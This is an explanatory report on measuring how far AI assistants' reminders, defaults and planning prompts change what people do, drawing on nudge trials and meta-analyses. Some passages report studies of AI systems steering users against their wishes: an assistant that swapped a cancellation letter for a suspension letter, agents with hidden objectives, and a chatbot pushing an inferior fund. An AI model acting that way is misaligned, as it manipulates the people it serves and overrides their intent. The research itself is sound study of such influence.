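# Measuring how far an AI assistant's reminders and defaults can influence what people do

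## What reminders, defaults and planning prompts are, and what counts as influence

Reminders, defaults and planning prompts are ways to change what people do by changing how or when they face a choice. All three are nudges, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized in a 2008 book. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or adding a notable incentive. Most nudges have used the same letter or enrollment rule for everybody. An AI assistant, a program that converses with a person and carries out tasks for them, can apply the same techniques to one person at a time, many times a day.

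A reminder is a message that brings an action to mind near the time when the person can take it, such as a dentist's text the evening before an appointment. A reminder doesn't change the person's options or the money or effort each one takes.

A default is the option that takes effect, or is already selected, if a person does nothing. In an interview on the World Economic Forum's site (2021), Thaler and Sunstein described a change of default in the American free school meals program. Families used to have to opt in. After the change, children whom the school or locality knew to be poor got the meals automatically, and at last count 15 million children were eating them.

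A planning prompt is a request for a person to state when, where or how they will do something. An example is "What day will you get your flu shot, and how will you get to the clinic?"

Reminders, defaults and planning prompts can work without changing what someone believes or wants. Persuasion works by changing one or the other, as when a doctor explains why the flu shot is worth having. An incentive changes the rewards or penalties attached to an option, and compulsion takes options away. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, while banning junk food is compulsion. The boundaries between these categories are a matter of degree. A default that takes forty minutes on hold to change is no longer a nudge, even if it is labeled "optional", because opting out is too much of a burden.

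In this report's wider sense, influence is the difference an assistant makes to what people do, whether or not they change their minds. Some research on AI focuses on persuasion. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by Gausen on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, defines influence as an AI system convincing a human to take an action. That definition is too narrow for defaults, because a preselected setting still governs what happens to someone who never opens the settings page and has not been convinced of anything.

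### What current assistants control

Consumer assistants already have much of the access they need. According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, as of late November 2026, ChatGPT can send reminders by push notification or email and watch for changes such as a package being delivered. On some paid plans, it can run recurring tasks as often as once an hour. Some plans also let it respond to activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub up to 720 times a day. A task may pause for the user's approval before it sends a message or changes outside data.

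AI agents that operate a screen much as a person would can make purchases and change settings. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work with operating systems and browsers, make purchases and conduct financial transactions. The underlying models can also use calendars as tools. Like people, such agents respond to nudges. In a simulated grocery store with 3,600 agents, preselected products shifted what the agents bought, so a shop's defaults can affect a person whose assistant shops for them.

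It is less clear how much people will use all this. In October, Siegler (2026) noted in *Profoundly Proactive* that Meta's assistant Muse still topped the App Store six weeks after launch, and that most people had no idea what to do with such tools.

Reminders and defaults can combine. For example, connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create a "Weekly finances update" that the user never requested. Each update is a reminder, and receiving them is the default until the user pauses or deletes the task.

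### Hard cases

A drafted reply awaiting approval looks like a default, but nothing is sent if the person does nothing, so the default is not to reply. But the draft already fills in what to say, and the person has to do some work to replace it.

People can keep a draft's wording and still reject its conclusion. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed analysts who reviewed security alerts on a university network while an AI companion drafted their closing reports. Across 108 tickets, the analysts reused some or all of the draft 91% of the time but agreed with the companion's verdict only 67% of the time. Analysts who struck out its recommendation still reused a median of 94.2% of the draft, compared with 97.2% for those who kept the recommendation.

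The reverse can also happen, with the draft deciding the action against the person's own wishes. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants in which one group had an assistant that replaced the cancellation letter they were meant to get with a suspension letter. In that group, 75.0% sent the suspension letter, including 11 people who reported that their final intention was to cancel. For those 11, the draft changed the action without changing the stated wish. Some of them may not have read the letter closely, but inattention is one way defaults work.

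A calendar slot that the assistant has already booked ("You're booked for Tuesday at six") is a default, because the appointment stands if the person does nothing. A planning prompt ("When do you want to go to the gym?") also settles a time and place, but the person chooses them. "Does Tuesday at six work?" is a bit of both, because it asks the person to plan but suggests an answer. If the gym charges for late cancellation, the person also has a financial incentive to keep the booking.

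The order of a ranked list is a nudge, but the list is not a default because it selects nothing. Labeling the top item "best for you" adds a claim about its merits, which is mild persuasion. The list becomes a default if the assistant ticks the first item, or buys it when the user doesn't answer. Even a list with nothing ticked can influence choices considerably. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared unaided clinicians with clinicians who saw an AI's list of "options to consider" for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Unaided clinicians chose one of the listed plans 15.6% of the time, compared with 38.5% for those who saw the list.

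The last case is a reminder that contains an argument. In TechRadar's *I just tried ChatGPT's new 'Scheduled Tasks' feature*, a reviewer asked ChatGPT for help with saxophone practice. ChatGPT promised reminders on three evenings a week and offered to keep them "encouraging". The first one included links to songs worth learning. A plain reminder would be "Saxophone, 7 p.m." Encouragement is persuasion because it works on what the person wants, and the links save the effort of choosing what to play. A trial that compares this message with no message measures the combined effect of the timing, the encouragement and the links. To measure the effect of timing alone, researchers would need a third group that gets the plain reminder.

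### How a trial measures influence

Influence is the difference between what people do and what they would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. A randomized trial estimates it by randomly assigning each person to a treatment group, which gets the nudge, or a control group, which does not. With enough people, the two groups are alike in motivation, memory and everything else except the nudge. If their behavior then differs by more than chance would produce, the nudge is the cause. The 67% figure for the security analysts has no such comparison. Many of them might have reached the same verdict alone, so the figure measures agreement rather than influence.

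Researchers report the size of an effect in several ways, including percentage points and relative change. Suppose 10% of the control group and 12% of the treatment group book a check-up. The effect is 2 percentage points, or a 20% relative increase. The two measures are easy to mix up. The sepsis paper describes the rise from 15.6% to 38.5% as "22.9% more often", but the rise is 22.9 percentage points, or about 147% in relative terms.

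The standardized effect, d, puts different kinds of outcome on one scale, so that reviewers can pool studies of steps walked with studies of dollars saved. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common conversion starts from the odds, p/(1 − p), in each group:

d = (√3/π) × ln(odds in the treatment group ÷ odds in the control group)

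The measures for the sepsis results, which the paper also splits by whether the AI's advice was good or poor, are as follows.

| AI's list | Unaided clinicians choosing a listed plan | Clinicians with the list | Points | Ratio | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 15.6% | 38.5% | 22.9 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Good advice | 29.7% | 57.2% | 27.5 | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| Poor advice | 1.8% | 17.8% | 16.0 | 9.9 | 1.36 |

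Good advice had the larger effect in percentage points, but poor advice had the larger effect by ratio or Cohen's d. This is because very few unaided clinicians choose a bad plan, and any increase looks larger on those measures when the starting rate is low. Percentage points are the right unit for measuring how many people an assistant influences.

Not everyone assigned to a nudge receives it. Intention-to-treat analysis counts people in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they received the nudge. Say a trial assigns 1,000 people to a phone reminder and 400 of them have notifications switched off. If the share who act is 3 percentage points higher across all 1,000 than in the control group, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. If the reminder did nothing to the 400 who never saw it, the effect on the other 600 is 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 points. Comparing people who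 opened the reminder with people who did not is unreliable, because the openers were probably more diligent to begin with.

People can also turn the assistant down, and they do so more often as its role grows. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) picked "no advisor" in 12% of choices when the AI's role was to be consulted, 27% when it was to draft, and 38% when it was to act. If people turned the assistant down in 38% of choices, and it shifted half of the rest, it would shift only 31% of all choices.

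### The choice of comparison

The measured size of an assistant's influence depends on which groups the researchers compare, and the control group need not be people without an assistant. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which participants chose between two index funds. One fund paid more whatever the market did, but the fees made that hard to spot. Some participants had no advice. Others talked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. The experiment tested persuasion rather than a default, but the influence is calculated the same way for both.

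Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. That share rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot therefore raised the share by about 24 points or lowered it by about 29 compared with no assistant, and the difference between its two settings was 52.8 points.

Another possible baseline is a neutral assistant. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 participants used either an agent built to benefit the user or one of two agents with hidden objectives. This comparison separates the effect of the assistant's slant from the effect of having an assistant at all. But it is hard to decide what counts as neutral. When Greubel and colleagues simply asked their model which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 queries. A neutral version would presumably have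 led people to the better fund about as well as the version promoting it did. Measured against that baseline, promoting the better fund would have almost no influence, while promoting the worse one would have an influence of about 53 points.

The opposite-settings contrast does away with the neutral version. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the assistant favors option A or option B, and a share c of decisions goes to whichever option it favors. When it favors A, people choose A in a share c of cases. When it favors B, they choose A in the remaining 1 − c. The contrast is the difference between the two:

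c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

At c = 50%, people follow the assistant no more often than chance, and the contrast, 2c − 1, is zero. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that professional analysts went with an AI agent's randomly assigned lean 86% of the time, which gives a contrast of 2 × 0.86 − 1, or 72 points.

The 72 is the better estimate of the percentage of decisions that the assistant settled. If each decision either follows the assistant or would have come out the same regardless, and nobody picks an option just to defy it, then 72% of decisions follow the assistant. The other 28% are fixed, and in half of those, or 14% of all decisions, the coin lands on the option the person was going to choose. Choices therefore match the coin in 72% plus 14%, or 86%, of decisions.

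If people follow one setting more readily than the other, the contrast is the sum of the two rates of following minus 1. In the fund experiment, 87.2% followed the push toward the better fund and 65.6% followed the push toward the worse one, which again gives 52.8 points. With more than two options, chance agreement falls and the formula changes. The 240 participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) ranked three stocks while an AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, so chance agreement was one in six. For k options, each equally likely to be the favored one, an agreement rate of c gives an average contrast of (kc − 1)/(k − 1), which reduces to 2c − 1 when k is 2.

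The contrast doesn't show what people would have chosen without the assistant. A gap of 72 points might come from a shift of 36 points in each direction, or almost entirely from a shift in one direction. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a comparison group that doesn't use the assistant.

### Influence and harm

None of these measures depends on whether the person ends up better off. The fund chatbot influenced two groups of investors roughly equally, but it helped one group and cost the other money. A trial could find that a pill reminder the user asked for and a pre-ticked subscription the user would never have wanted each change what 5 people in 100 do. Thaler used to sign copies of the nudge book with "Nudge for good", which he called a plea.

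Judging harm requires a separate standard. Greubel and colleagues had an unusually clear one, because one fund beat the other in every state of the market. Yang proposes another, "faithful enactment", which is whether the completed action carries out the user's instruction. Many everyday decisions have no right answer to check against. The stocks in *Annie, Are You Okay?* were comparably good by design, so that the researchers could measure influence without assuming that the AI was right. An assistant that steers a million people toward one of three equally sound stocks has a lot of influence, though it might be hard to find a user it has harmed.

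## How large the average effect is, and how far published studies overstate it

The fullest record of the effects of ordinary nudges comes from two American "nudge units", teams that help government agencies test changes to their letters, emails and forms. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. From 2015 on, both units kept a report on every trial they ran, including the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) gathered the results up to July 2019 in *RCTs to Scale*. To their knowledge, only 16 of the trials they analyzed had become academic papers.

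DellaVigna and Linos kept the randomized trials that had a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome and offered no financial incentive. That left 126 trials of 241 nudges, covering 23 million people. One trial tested a simpler email asking service members to re-enroll in a savings plan. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who acted by 1.4 percentage points over a control-group rate of 17.3%, a relative increase of 8.0%. They then applied the same filters to nudge trials in academic journals, which they found through two earlier reviews. In those 26 trials, with 74 nudges and about 505,000 people, the average effect was 8.7 percentage points over a control-group rate of 26.0%, a relative increase of about 33%.

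Most of the government nudges had effects below even the smaller average. The median nudge added 0.5 points, and three-quarters added 1.4 points or less. DellaVigna and Linos fit the results well by assuming two groups of trials, with 78% centered on 0.35 points and the rest on about 5. The biggest successes included reminders to pay a sewer bill and emails prompting people to set up automatic payment of city bills.

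### How selective publication inflates an average

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the nudge does nothing. Significant results are more likely to be published, because journals prefer them or because researchers don't write up the others. This publication bias makes the average published effect too high, especially when samples are small.

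Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials of a nudge that really raises a 26% rate to 27%. Each trial has 484 people in the treatment group, the median in the journal sample, and the same number in the control group. The standard error, which measures how far a trial's result typically strays from the truth by chance, is:

√(0.26 × 0.74/484 + 0.27 × 0.73/484) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

A result counts as significant only if it is at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a trial must find a gain of at least 5.6 points, more than five times the true effect. About 54 of the 1,000 trials will find a gain that large by luck, and their average gain will be 6.8 points. If journals publish only those 54, readers will think the nudge is nearly seven times as strong as it is, even though nobody has faked or miscalculated anything.

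Milder selection also distorts the average. If each of the other 946 trials has a one-in-ten chance of publication, about 95 will appear, and the published average will be 2.9 points. Larger samples make this distortion much smaller. With 10,006 people per group, the median size of a treatment group in the nudge-unit trials, the standard error is 0.6 points. About 360 of the 1,000 trials would then find a significant gain, and the average gain in those trials would be 1.6 points.

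DellaVigna and Linos found signs of selective publication in the journal trials. The strongest result in a paper was less than one standard error above the threshold for statistical significance in nine papers, and less than one standard error below it in only two. They estimated that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with one. Correcting for this lowers the journal average from 8.7 percentage points to 3.9, which explains 4.8 points, or 66%, of the 7.3-point gap between the journals and the nudge units. A version of their model that also accounts for the type of nudge gives 77%, and they put the share at about 70% overall.

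They also simulated what each set of trials would have shown with the other set's sample sizes and publication patterns. The figures are average effects in percentage points.

| Conditions | Journal trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Small samples, selective publication | 7.33 | 3.35 |
| Large samples, selective publication | 6.26 | 2.43 |
| Small samples, everything published | 3.81 | 1.39 |
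| Large samples, everything published | 3.78 | 1.40 |

Small samples barely change the average when everything is published. With selective publication, they raise the nudge-unit average from 2.43 to 3.35.

Differences between the nudges explain most of the remaining gap. Researchers delivered 28% of the journal nudges in person, compared with under 1% of the government ones, and in-person nudges tended to have larger effects. Academic involvement doesn't seem to matter, since federal trials with a faculty member on the team averaged 1.0 point.

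### How firm the 70% is

The 66% estimate has a standard error of 26 percentage points, so selective publication could plausibly explain anything from about 15% of the gap to all of it. An earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), found that publication bias could account for the full difference. That finding rested partly on a regression suggesting that journal trials with very large samples would have effects of only about 1 percentage point. But small trials can also show larger effects without publication bias, because researchers who rightly expect a big effect don't need many participants.

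The 8.7-point average may itself be unsound. In *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) objected that such averages combine results that cannot be compared and include invalid tests. DellaVigna and Linos responded that the criticisms were "largely fair" and conceded that their data control "was not flawless". If some of the largest journal effects are invalid, part of the gap comes from those errors rather than from missing studies.

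The measured effect also depends on what a trial counts as success. *Scaling Nudges*, an analysis of 123 trials, found smaller effects among people with little prior inclination to act and when researchers measured outcomes broadly. For example, if a clinic texts its patients about flu shots and some come in instead of going to a pharmacy, the clinic's count rises even though no more people are vaccinated.

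These doubts apply to the journal average and the reasons for the gap. The 1.4-point estimate is much more reliable because it comes from a complete set of trials with large samples.

### What forecasters expected

DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people, including academics and nudge-unit staff, to predict the results. The median forecast for the nudge-unit trials was 4 points. Researchers who had never run a field experiment expected 5.0 points, those who had run at least five expected 3.5, and nudge-unit staff expected 1.95.

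The median academic predicted an effect of 7.0 points for the journal trials, fairly close to the published 8.7. Nudge-unit staff predicted only 3.3 points, far below the published figure but close to the 3.9 points that remain after correcting for publication bias.

Overoptimistic forecasts lead to trials that are too small. The sample size a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect of 1.4 percentage points takes nearly 40 times as many people as detecting one of 8.7 points from a similar starting rate.

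### The dispute over the PNAS meta-analysis

In 2022, Mertens, Herberz, Hahnel and Brosch published a broader meta-analysis (a pooling of results from other studies) in PNAS. It included defaults and found an average effect of d = 0.43 across 447 effects from 212 publications. For a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 17.3%, that would be a gain of 14 percentage points, ten times the nudge-unit average.

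Mertens and colleagues calculated that the average effect would fall to 0.31 if publication bias was moderate and to 0.08 if it was severe. They thought the data only partly supported severe bias, and they kept the unadjusted 0.43 as the headline figure. The statistician Elizabeth Tipton objected on Andrew Gelman's blog, statmodeling, that researchers who adjust an observational study for confounding would never put the unadjusted figure in the abstract.

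In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) combined many statistical models with different assumptions about how results get published, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. This meant they didn't have to assume that the bias was either moderate or severe. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.14. For "assistance" nudges, which include reminders, it fell from 0.22 to 0.01. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.43, so a sizable effect remained possible.

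Maier and colleagues' finding of "no evidence" means that the data were inconclusive, not that they showed no effect. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no average effect" and "some average effect", was 0.95 for all nudges together, which favors neither. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect rose to 0.11, and the data favored an effect by about three to one. They also found evidence that effects varied in every category of nudge, and acknowledged that some nudges might work.

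Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They also argued against focusing on the average. Even if the severe-bias average of 0.08 was right, 95% of the effects would lie between about −0.9 and 1.1. That range includes large effects in both directions, so the average is of very little help to someone planning a particular nudge. Szaszi and colleagues wanted researchers to work out when and where nudges succeed. Until then, they saw no reason to expect large and consistent effects, with a few exceptions such as defaults, for which they cited a separate meta-analysis.

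In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) examined some of the studies behind the averages. The largest reminder effect came from a trial that sent bedtime text messages to teenagers. The texts had no significant effect on sleep across all 46 participants, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 white students, who did sleep longer. The largest food effect, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told Simmons and colleagues that it involved no nudging. They also noted that publication bias can make the average effect look too small, because researchers may not test a default that everyone already expects to work.

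In their *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues took this as a point about heterogeneity, the variation in effects between studies. Simmons and colleagues were objecting to averaging measures that aren't comparable, which is like averaging one height in stories with another in meters. Variation alone doesn't make an average meaningless, since a family's average height is still informative when its members' heights vary.

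Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) later offered the best defense of nudging. The corrections assumed that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Because the published effects bunch just above zero with a long tail to the right, the best-fitting curve is centered near zero, which makes about half the true effects negative. Since 91% of the effects that Mertens and colleagues collected were positive, the corrections imply that researchers found many negative effects and didn't publish them. But the published effects would look much the same if nudges rarely backfired, most did very little and a few did a lot. We can't tell from the published studies alone which explanation is right.

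The nudge-unit trials are a useful check because nobody filtered their results. Their effects have the lopsided distribution that Replication Index proposed, and DellaVigna and Linos found that a single bell curve fitted them badly. Nearly a quarter of these nudges had an effect of zero or less, compared with about 9% of the effects in the meta-analysis. This suggests that some failures are missing from journals, though far fewer than a symmetric curve would require.

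The government trials had an average log odds ratio of 0.27, which converts to a d of about 0.15. That is roughly a third of the figure from Mertens and colleagues, but well above the 0.04 from Maier and colleagues. It is also higher than a gain of 1.4 points would suggest, because d gives extra weight to gains from very low starting rates. Since the trials included no defaults, this figure may understate the effect of the full range of nudges.

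Replication Index also averaged only the positive half of the bell curve of effects from the method Maier and colleagues used, and got 0.26. This figure is less persuasive because a curve with the same spread centered on exactly zero would give 0.24, so it mostly reflects how much nudges vary. It is useful only to someone who can predict, or find out by testing, which nudges have positive effects.

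### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Newer reviews that correct for publication bias also find small averages. A working paper listed in New Economics Papers (2025) pooled earlier meta-analyses of nudges and related techniques and estimated a corrected average of 0.063, with a credible interval from 0.044 to 0.080. The standard deviation of the true effects was 0.129, about twice the average. If those effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between −0.19 and 0.32. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes another synthesis, which covers 14 meta-analyses with more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. Its corrected average was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two syntheses probably share many trials, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

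Reviews of single topics have been no more favorable. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence, after adjusting for publication bias, that behavioral interventions without incentives effectively mitigate climate change. Bartoš, a coauthor, helped develop the method that Maier and colleagues used. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (2025), which covers persuasion as well as nudges, reported a corrected average effect of 0.01. When the reviewers added 22 studies with weaker methods, the pooled effect was 0.2.

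A large average can be just as uninformative. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) reviewed nudges that encourage clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from treatment. The nudges multiplied the odds of a conversation by 4.17 on average, but the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall, was 0.37 to 46.74. If clinicians had these conversations with 20% of patients beforehand, the average effect would raise that share to 51%, but the prediction interval corresponds to shares from 8% to 92%. None of the randomized trials in the review had a low risk of bias.

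### What the nudge-unit average covers

The 1.4-point average effect comes mostly from messages. About 40% of the government nudges used email, 30% a letter and 22% a postcard, with some overlap. For 39% of the nudges, the control group also got a message, so those trials measured the benefit of a better message over an ordinary one.

The average doesn't apply to defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left out the only one of the units' trials that changed a default. They use the term strictly in their supplement, where booking someone a flu-shot appointment doesn't count as a default because a person who does nothing will still be unvaccinated.

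DellaVigna and Linos put reminders and planning prompts in one category, so they don't give separate figures for each. Nudges in that category averaged 2.5 points in the government trials, but a government nudge typically combined about two techniques, such as a reminder in simpler language. Across the journal and government trials combined, a reminder or planning prompt added only about 0.3 points after allowing for the nudge's other features, which is well within the margin of error.

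The 1.4 points best match an AI assistant sending a single message about an official task, such as paying a bill or renewing a benefit. The units checked the outcome about two months later on average. DellaVigna and Linos think 1.4 points is probably a lower bound on what behavioral science can do, partly because an agency can adopt the best version from each trial and build on it. An assistant could do this continuously, with many more versions. But the version that does best in a small test usually does so partly by chance, so its measured effect will be too high for the same reason that published effects are.

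## Reminders

A reminder can change what someone does only if they already intend to act but would otherwise forget or keep putting it off. They must also receive and notice the message, and be able to act on it right away or before they forget again. A reminder to get a flu shot has no effect on someone who has decided against it or who would have gotten one anyway.

These conditions put a ceiling on the effect:

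largest possible effect = share of people who intend to act but would not × share of those people who notice the message in time

Suppose 1,000 people have a parking permit to renew this month. 700 intend to renew, but only 500 of them would do so without a reminder. If 60% of the other 200, or 120 people, notice a reminder in time, it can raise the renewal rate by at most 12 percentage points (0.20 × 0.60). The real effect will usually be smaller. If a quarter of those 120 people see the reminder when they don't have their paperwork and never get back to it, the effect is 9 points.

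The 60% has to be the share who notice the reminder among people who would otherwise forget, since they may be worse than average at keeping up with messages. If only 40% of them notice it, the ceiling falls to 8 points. The ceiling also holds only if the message does nothing except remind. A text that mentions a $250 fine might persuade some of the 300 people who never meant to renew, and the effect could exceed 12 points.

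### Court dates

In New York City, people who miss a court date for a minor offense, such as trespassing in a park, can end up with a warrant for their arrest. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) tested whether text message reminders would lead more people to appear. Their trial covered 23,243 people who had given a phone number to the officer issuing the summons. Some got no texts, and the rest got texts seven days, three days and one day before the court date. Without texts, 37.9% missed court. The texts lowered that share by 8 percentage points on average.

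The effect of the texts depended on their content. Texts that gave the date and place and encouraged people to plan the trip cut missed court dates by 6.0 percentage points. Texts that warned of a warrant instead of encouraging planning cut them by 8.9 points, and a mix of the two cut them by 9.9. No group got only the date and place, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of reminding. That effect is probably no more than about 6 points, because the larger reductions came from texts with the warning, which may also have changed some people's minds about going.

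Fishbane and colleagues also ran an online experiment that supports the idea that people forget. New York residents imagined receiving a summons, looked at the form and did a short unrelated task. Afterwards, 19% of those who saw the city's old form recalled the court date, compared with 38% of those who saw a redesigned form with the date at the top.

A reminder also has to reach people. Only about 11% of those who received a summons had given a phone number, so an 8-point effect among them would lower the citywide rate of missed dates by about 0.9 points. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty programs, describes another court trial in which texts reached just 35% of the homeless defendants who were supposed to get one. The texts had no effect on that group's attendance. Even the homeless defendants who received a text were not significantly more likely to appear,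 so wrong phone numbers may not have been the only obstacle.

Results elsewhere have varied. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, randomly assigned 5,706 clients of a public defender's office in California to get reminders or not. Judges issued warrants for missed dates against 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of clients with them. Reminders also reduced the share who went to jail over a missed date from 6.2% to 4.8%. Of the five earlier text-message trials they list, two found large, statistically significant reductions in missed dates, two found smaller reductions that could have been due to chance, and the smallest trial found slightly more warrants among people who got texts. Emanuel and Ho found the largest relative reduction. Their texts to over 30,000 defendants cut missed hearings by 39% from a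 base of 21%. Letting defendants text back and forth with court staff made little further difference.

The California texts also asked clients to confirm that they would attend. Only 2.9% of those who confirmed got a warrant, compared with 16.8% of those who didn't. That gap is more than five times the effect of the reminders, and much of it may reflect who chose to reply.

### Vaccinations

Most people have a strong reason to show up in court, but many don't want a COVID booster. The trials of vaccination texts are much larger than the trials of court reminders, and the texts had smaller effects.

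In 2021, when COVID vaccines were new, Dai and colleagues ran one of the best-known reminder trials with patients of UCLA Health, a large Californian health system. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports that their texts raised the vaccination rate by 3.57 percentage points. *Tools for public health policy* reports a relative increase of 26%, which would put the rate without a text at about 14%. The most effective texts told patients to "claim" their dose.

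Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, returned to the same health system when an updated booster came out in 2022. They tested 14 text messages and analyzed 314,824 patients. Thirteen messages raised booster uptake, by 0.73 to 1.93 percentage points, from 12.39% among patients who got no text. Most of the extra content, such as correcting misconceptions or suggesting a flu shot at the same visit, did no better than a simple reminder. The effects were smaller than in 2021, perhaps because patients had been hearing about COVID vaccines for nearly two years, or because fewer of the patients still without a booster wanted one.

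Katherine Milkman and her colleagues have run several "megastudies", which test many messages at once on a single population. In one, nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients got one of 22 flu-shot messages or no message. According to The Communication Initiative, a network that summarizes research on communication, 29.4% of patients without a message got a flu shot at a Walmart pharmacy that fall. The messages raised that rate by 2.0 percentage points on average. The best one raised it by 2.9, though part of that increase is probably due to chance.

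*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reminders work better when acting on them is also made easier. It covered 3.66 million CVS pharmacy patients who had already had their initial COVID vaccinations. Patients got either no message or two sets of texts a week apart, and for 50,000 of them the texts also offered a free round-trip Lyft ride to the pharmacy. Within 30 days, 5.09% of patients without a message got a booster at CVS. The eight kinds of message raised that by 1.05 percentage points on average. The free-ride version added 0.97 points, about the same as the basic reminder's 1.01. Given the sample sizes, the ride offer is unlikely to have added more than about 0.2 points to the effect of the basic reminder.

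Both laypeople and behavioral scientists had predicted that the rides would work best, but these patients had all been vaccinated before, so few can have lacked a way to reach a vaccination site. The reminders raised uptake more among patients who had already had at least one booster, by about 1.5 percentage points, as one would expect if reminders mostly help people who are already willing.

The Walmart and CVS trials counted only shots given at their own pharmacies, so the true effect on vaccination could be smaller than 1 or 2 points if some people would otherwise have had the shot elsewhere.

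### Savings

Saving is a harder case for a reminder, because people have to remember expenses that are still months away. Karlan, McConnell and colleagues (2010), in *Getting to the Top of Mind*, proposed a model in which people keep everyday spending in mind but overlook some of the larger costs ahead, such as school fees or car registration. Say someone earns y a month and will face one such cost, of 1 unit, in each of T months. A person who foresees them all spends y − 1 a month on everything else. A person who thinks of each future cost only with probability θ will, on average, spend this much in the first month:

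y − [1 + θ(T − 1)]/T

With 12 months and θ = 0.5, they hold back about 0.54 units when they need to hold back 1. Later they have to cut spending, borrow or go without. A reminder raises θ, so they save more even though their income and wishes haven't changed.

Karlan and colleagues tested reminders at banks in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines, with customers who had just opened an account to save toward a goal. Some customers got a monthly reminder by text or letter, which raised the amount they saved at the bank by 6%. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, reports a gain of 3 percentage points on a base of 55% for savings outcomes. In the 2010 analysis, reminders that mentioned the customer's own goal worked twice as well as those that didn't. *Getting to the Top of Mind*, the later published version, singles out messages that mentioned both the goal and a financial incentive.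 Besides reminding customers, those messages may have given them another reason to save.

The trials are easier to compare if each gain is divided by the share of people who would not have acted without a reminder.

| Trial | Acted without a reminder | Gain in points | Gain as a share of those who would not have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court hearings, Emanuel and Ho | 79% | 8.2 | 39% |
| Court dates, Fishbane and colleagues | 62.1% | 8.0 | 21% |
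| Court dates, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 87.9% | 2.5 | 20% |
| Savings, Innovations for Poverty Action | 55% | 3 | 7% |
| Flu shots at Walmart, The Communication Initiative | 29.4% | 2.0 | 3% |
| Boosters at UCLA Health, Saccardo and colleagues | 12.4% | 0.7 to 1.9 | 1% to 2% |
| Boosters at CVS, Milkman and colleagues | 5.1% | 1.05 | 1% |

The share was 39% for hearings that people are legally required to attend and about 1% for a booster that many had decided against. The trials also differed in how many messages they sent and how long they tracked people, so intention may not explain the whole pattern. Still, the pattern suggests that the 1.4-point average for government nudges could underestimate the effect of reminders that a user has asked for. Someone who tells an assistant "remind me to renew my permit" has already shown that they intend to do it.

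### Timing

*The Effect of Reminders for Self-Set Goals on Productivity* (Abel, Harigaya and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, accidentally tested whether the timing of reminders matters. The researchers asked 10,187 volunteers who advise farmers in Rwanda to set goals for their own work, then texted some of them reminders of those goals. Because of logistical delays, about half of the workers due a reminder got it after they had finished the work, and these late reminders had no effect. Reminders that arrived during the working period raised an index of productivity by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical worker from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile.

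This result is also a check on the trial, because a late text could not have changed work that was already done. If the workers due a reminder had been more diligent than the others, those whose texts came late should have scored higher too. But the researchers had not planned the delays, so the workers who got their texts on time may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

The reminders worked for workers whose goals were in the middle half for ambition, but had no effect on those with the least or most ambitious goals. Workers with easy goals would probably have met them anyway, and those with unrealistic goals couldn't meet them even with a reminder.

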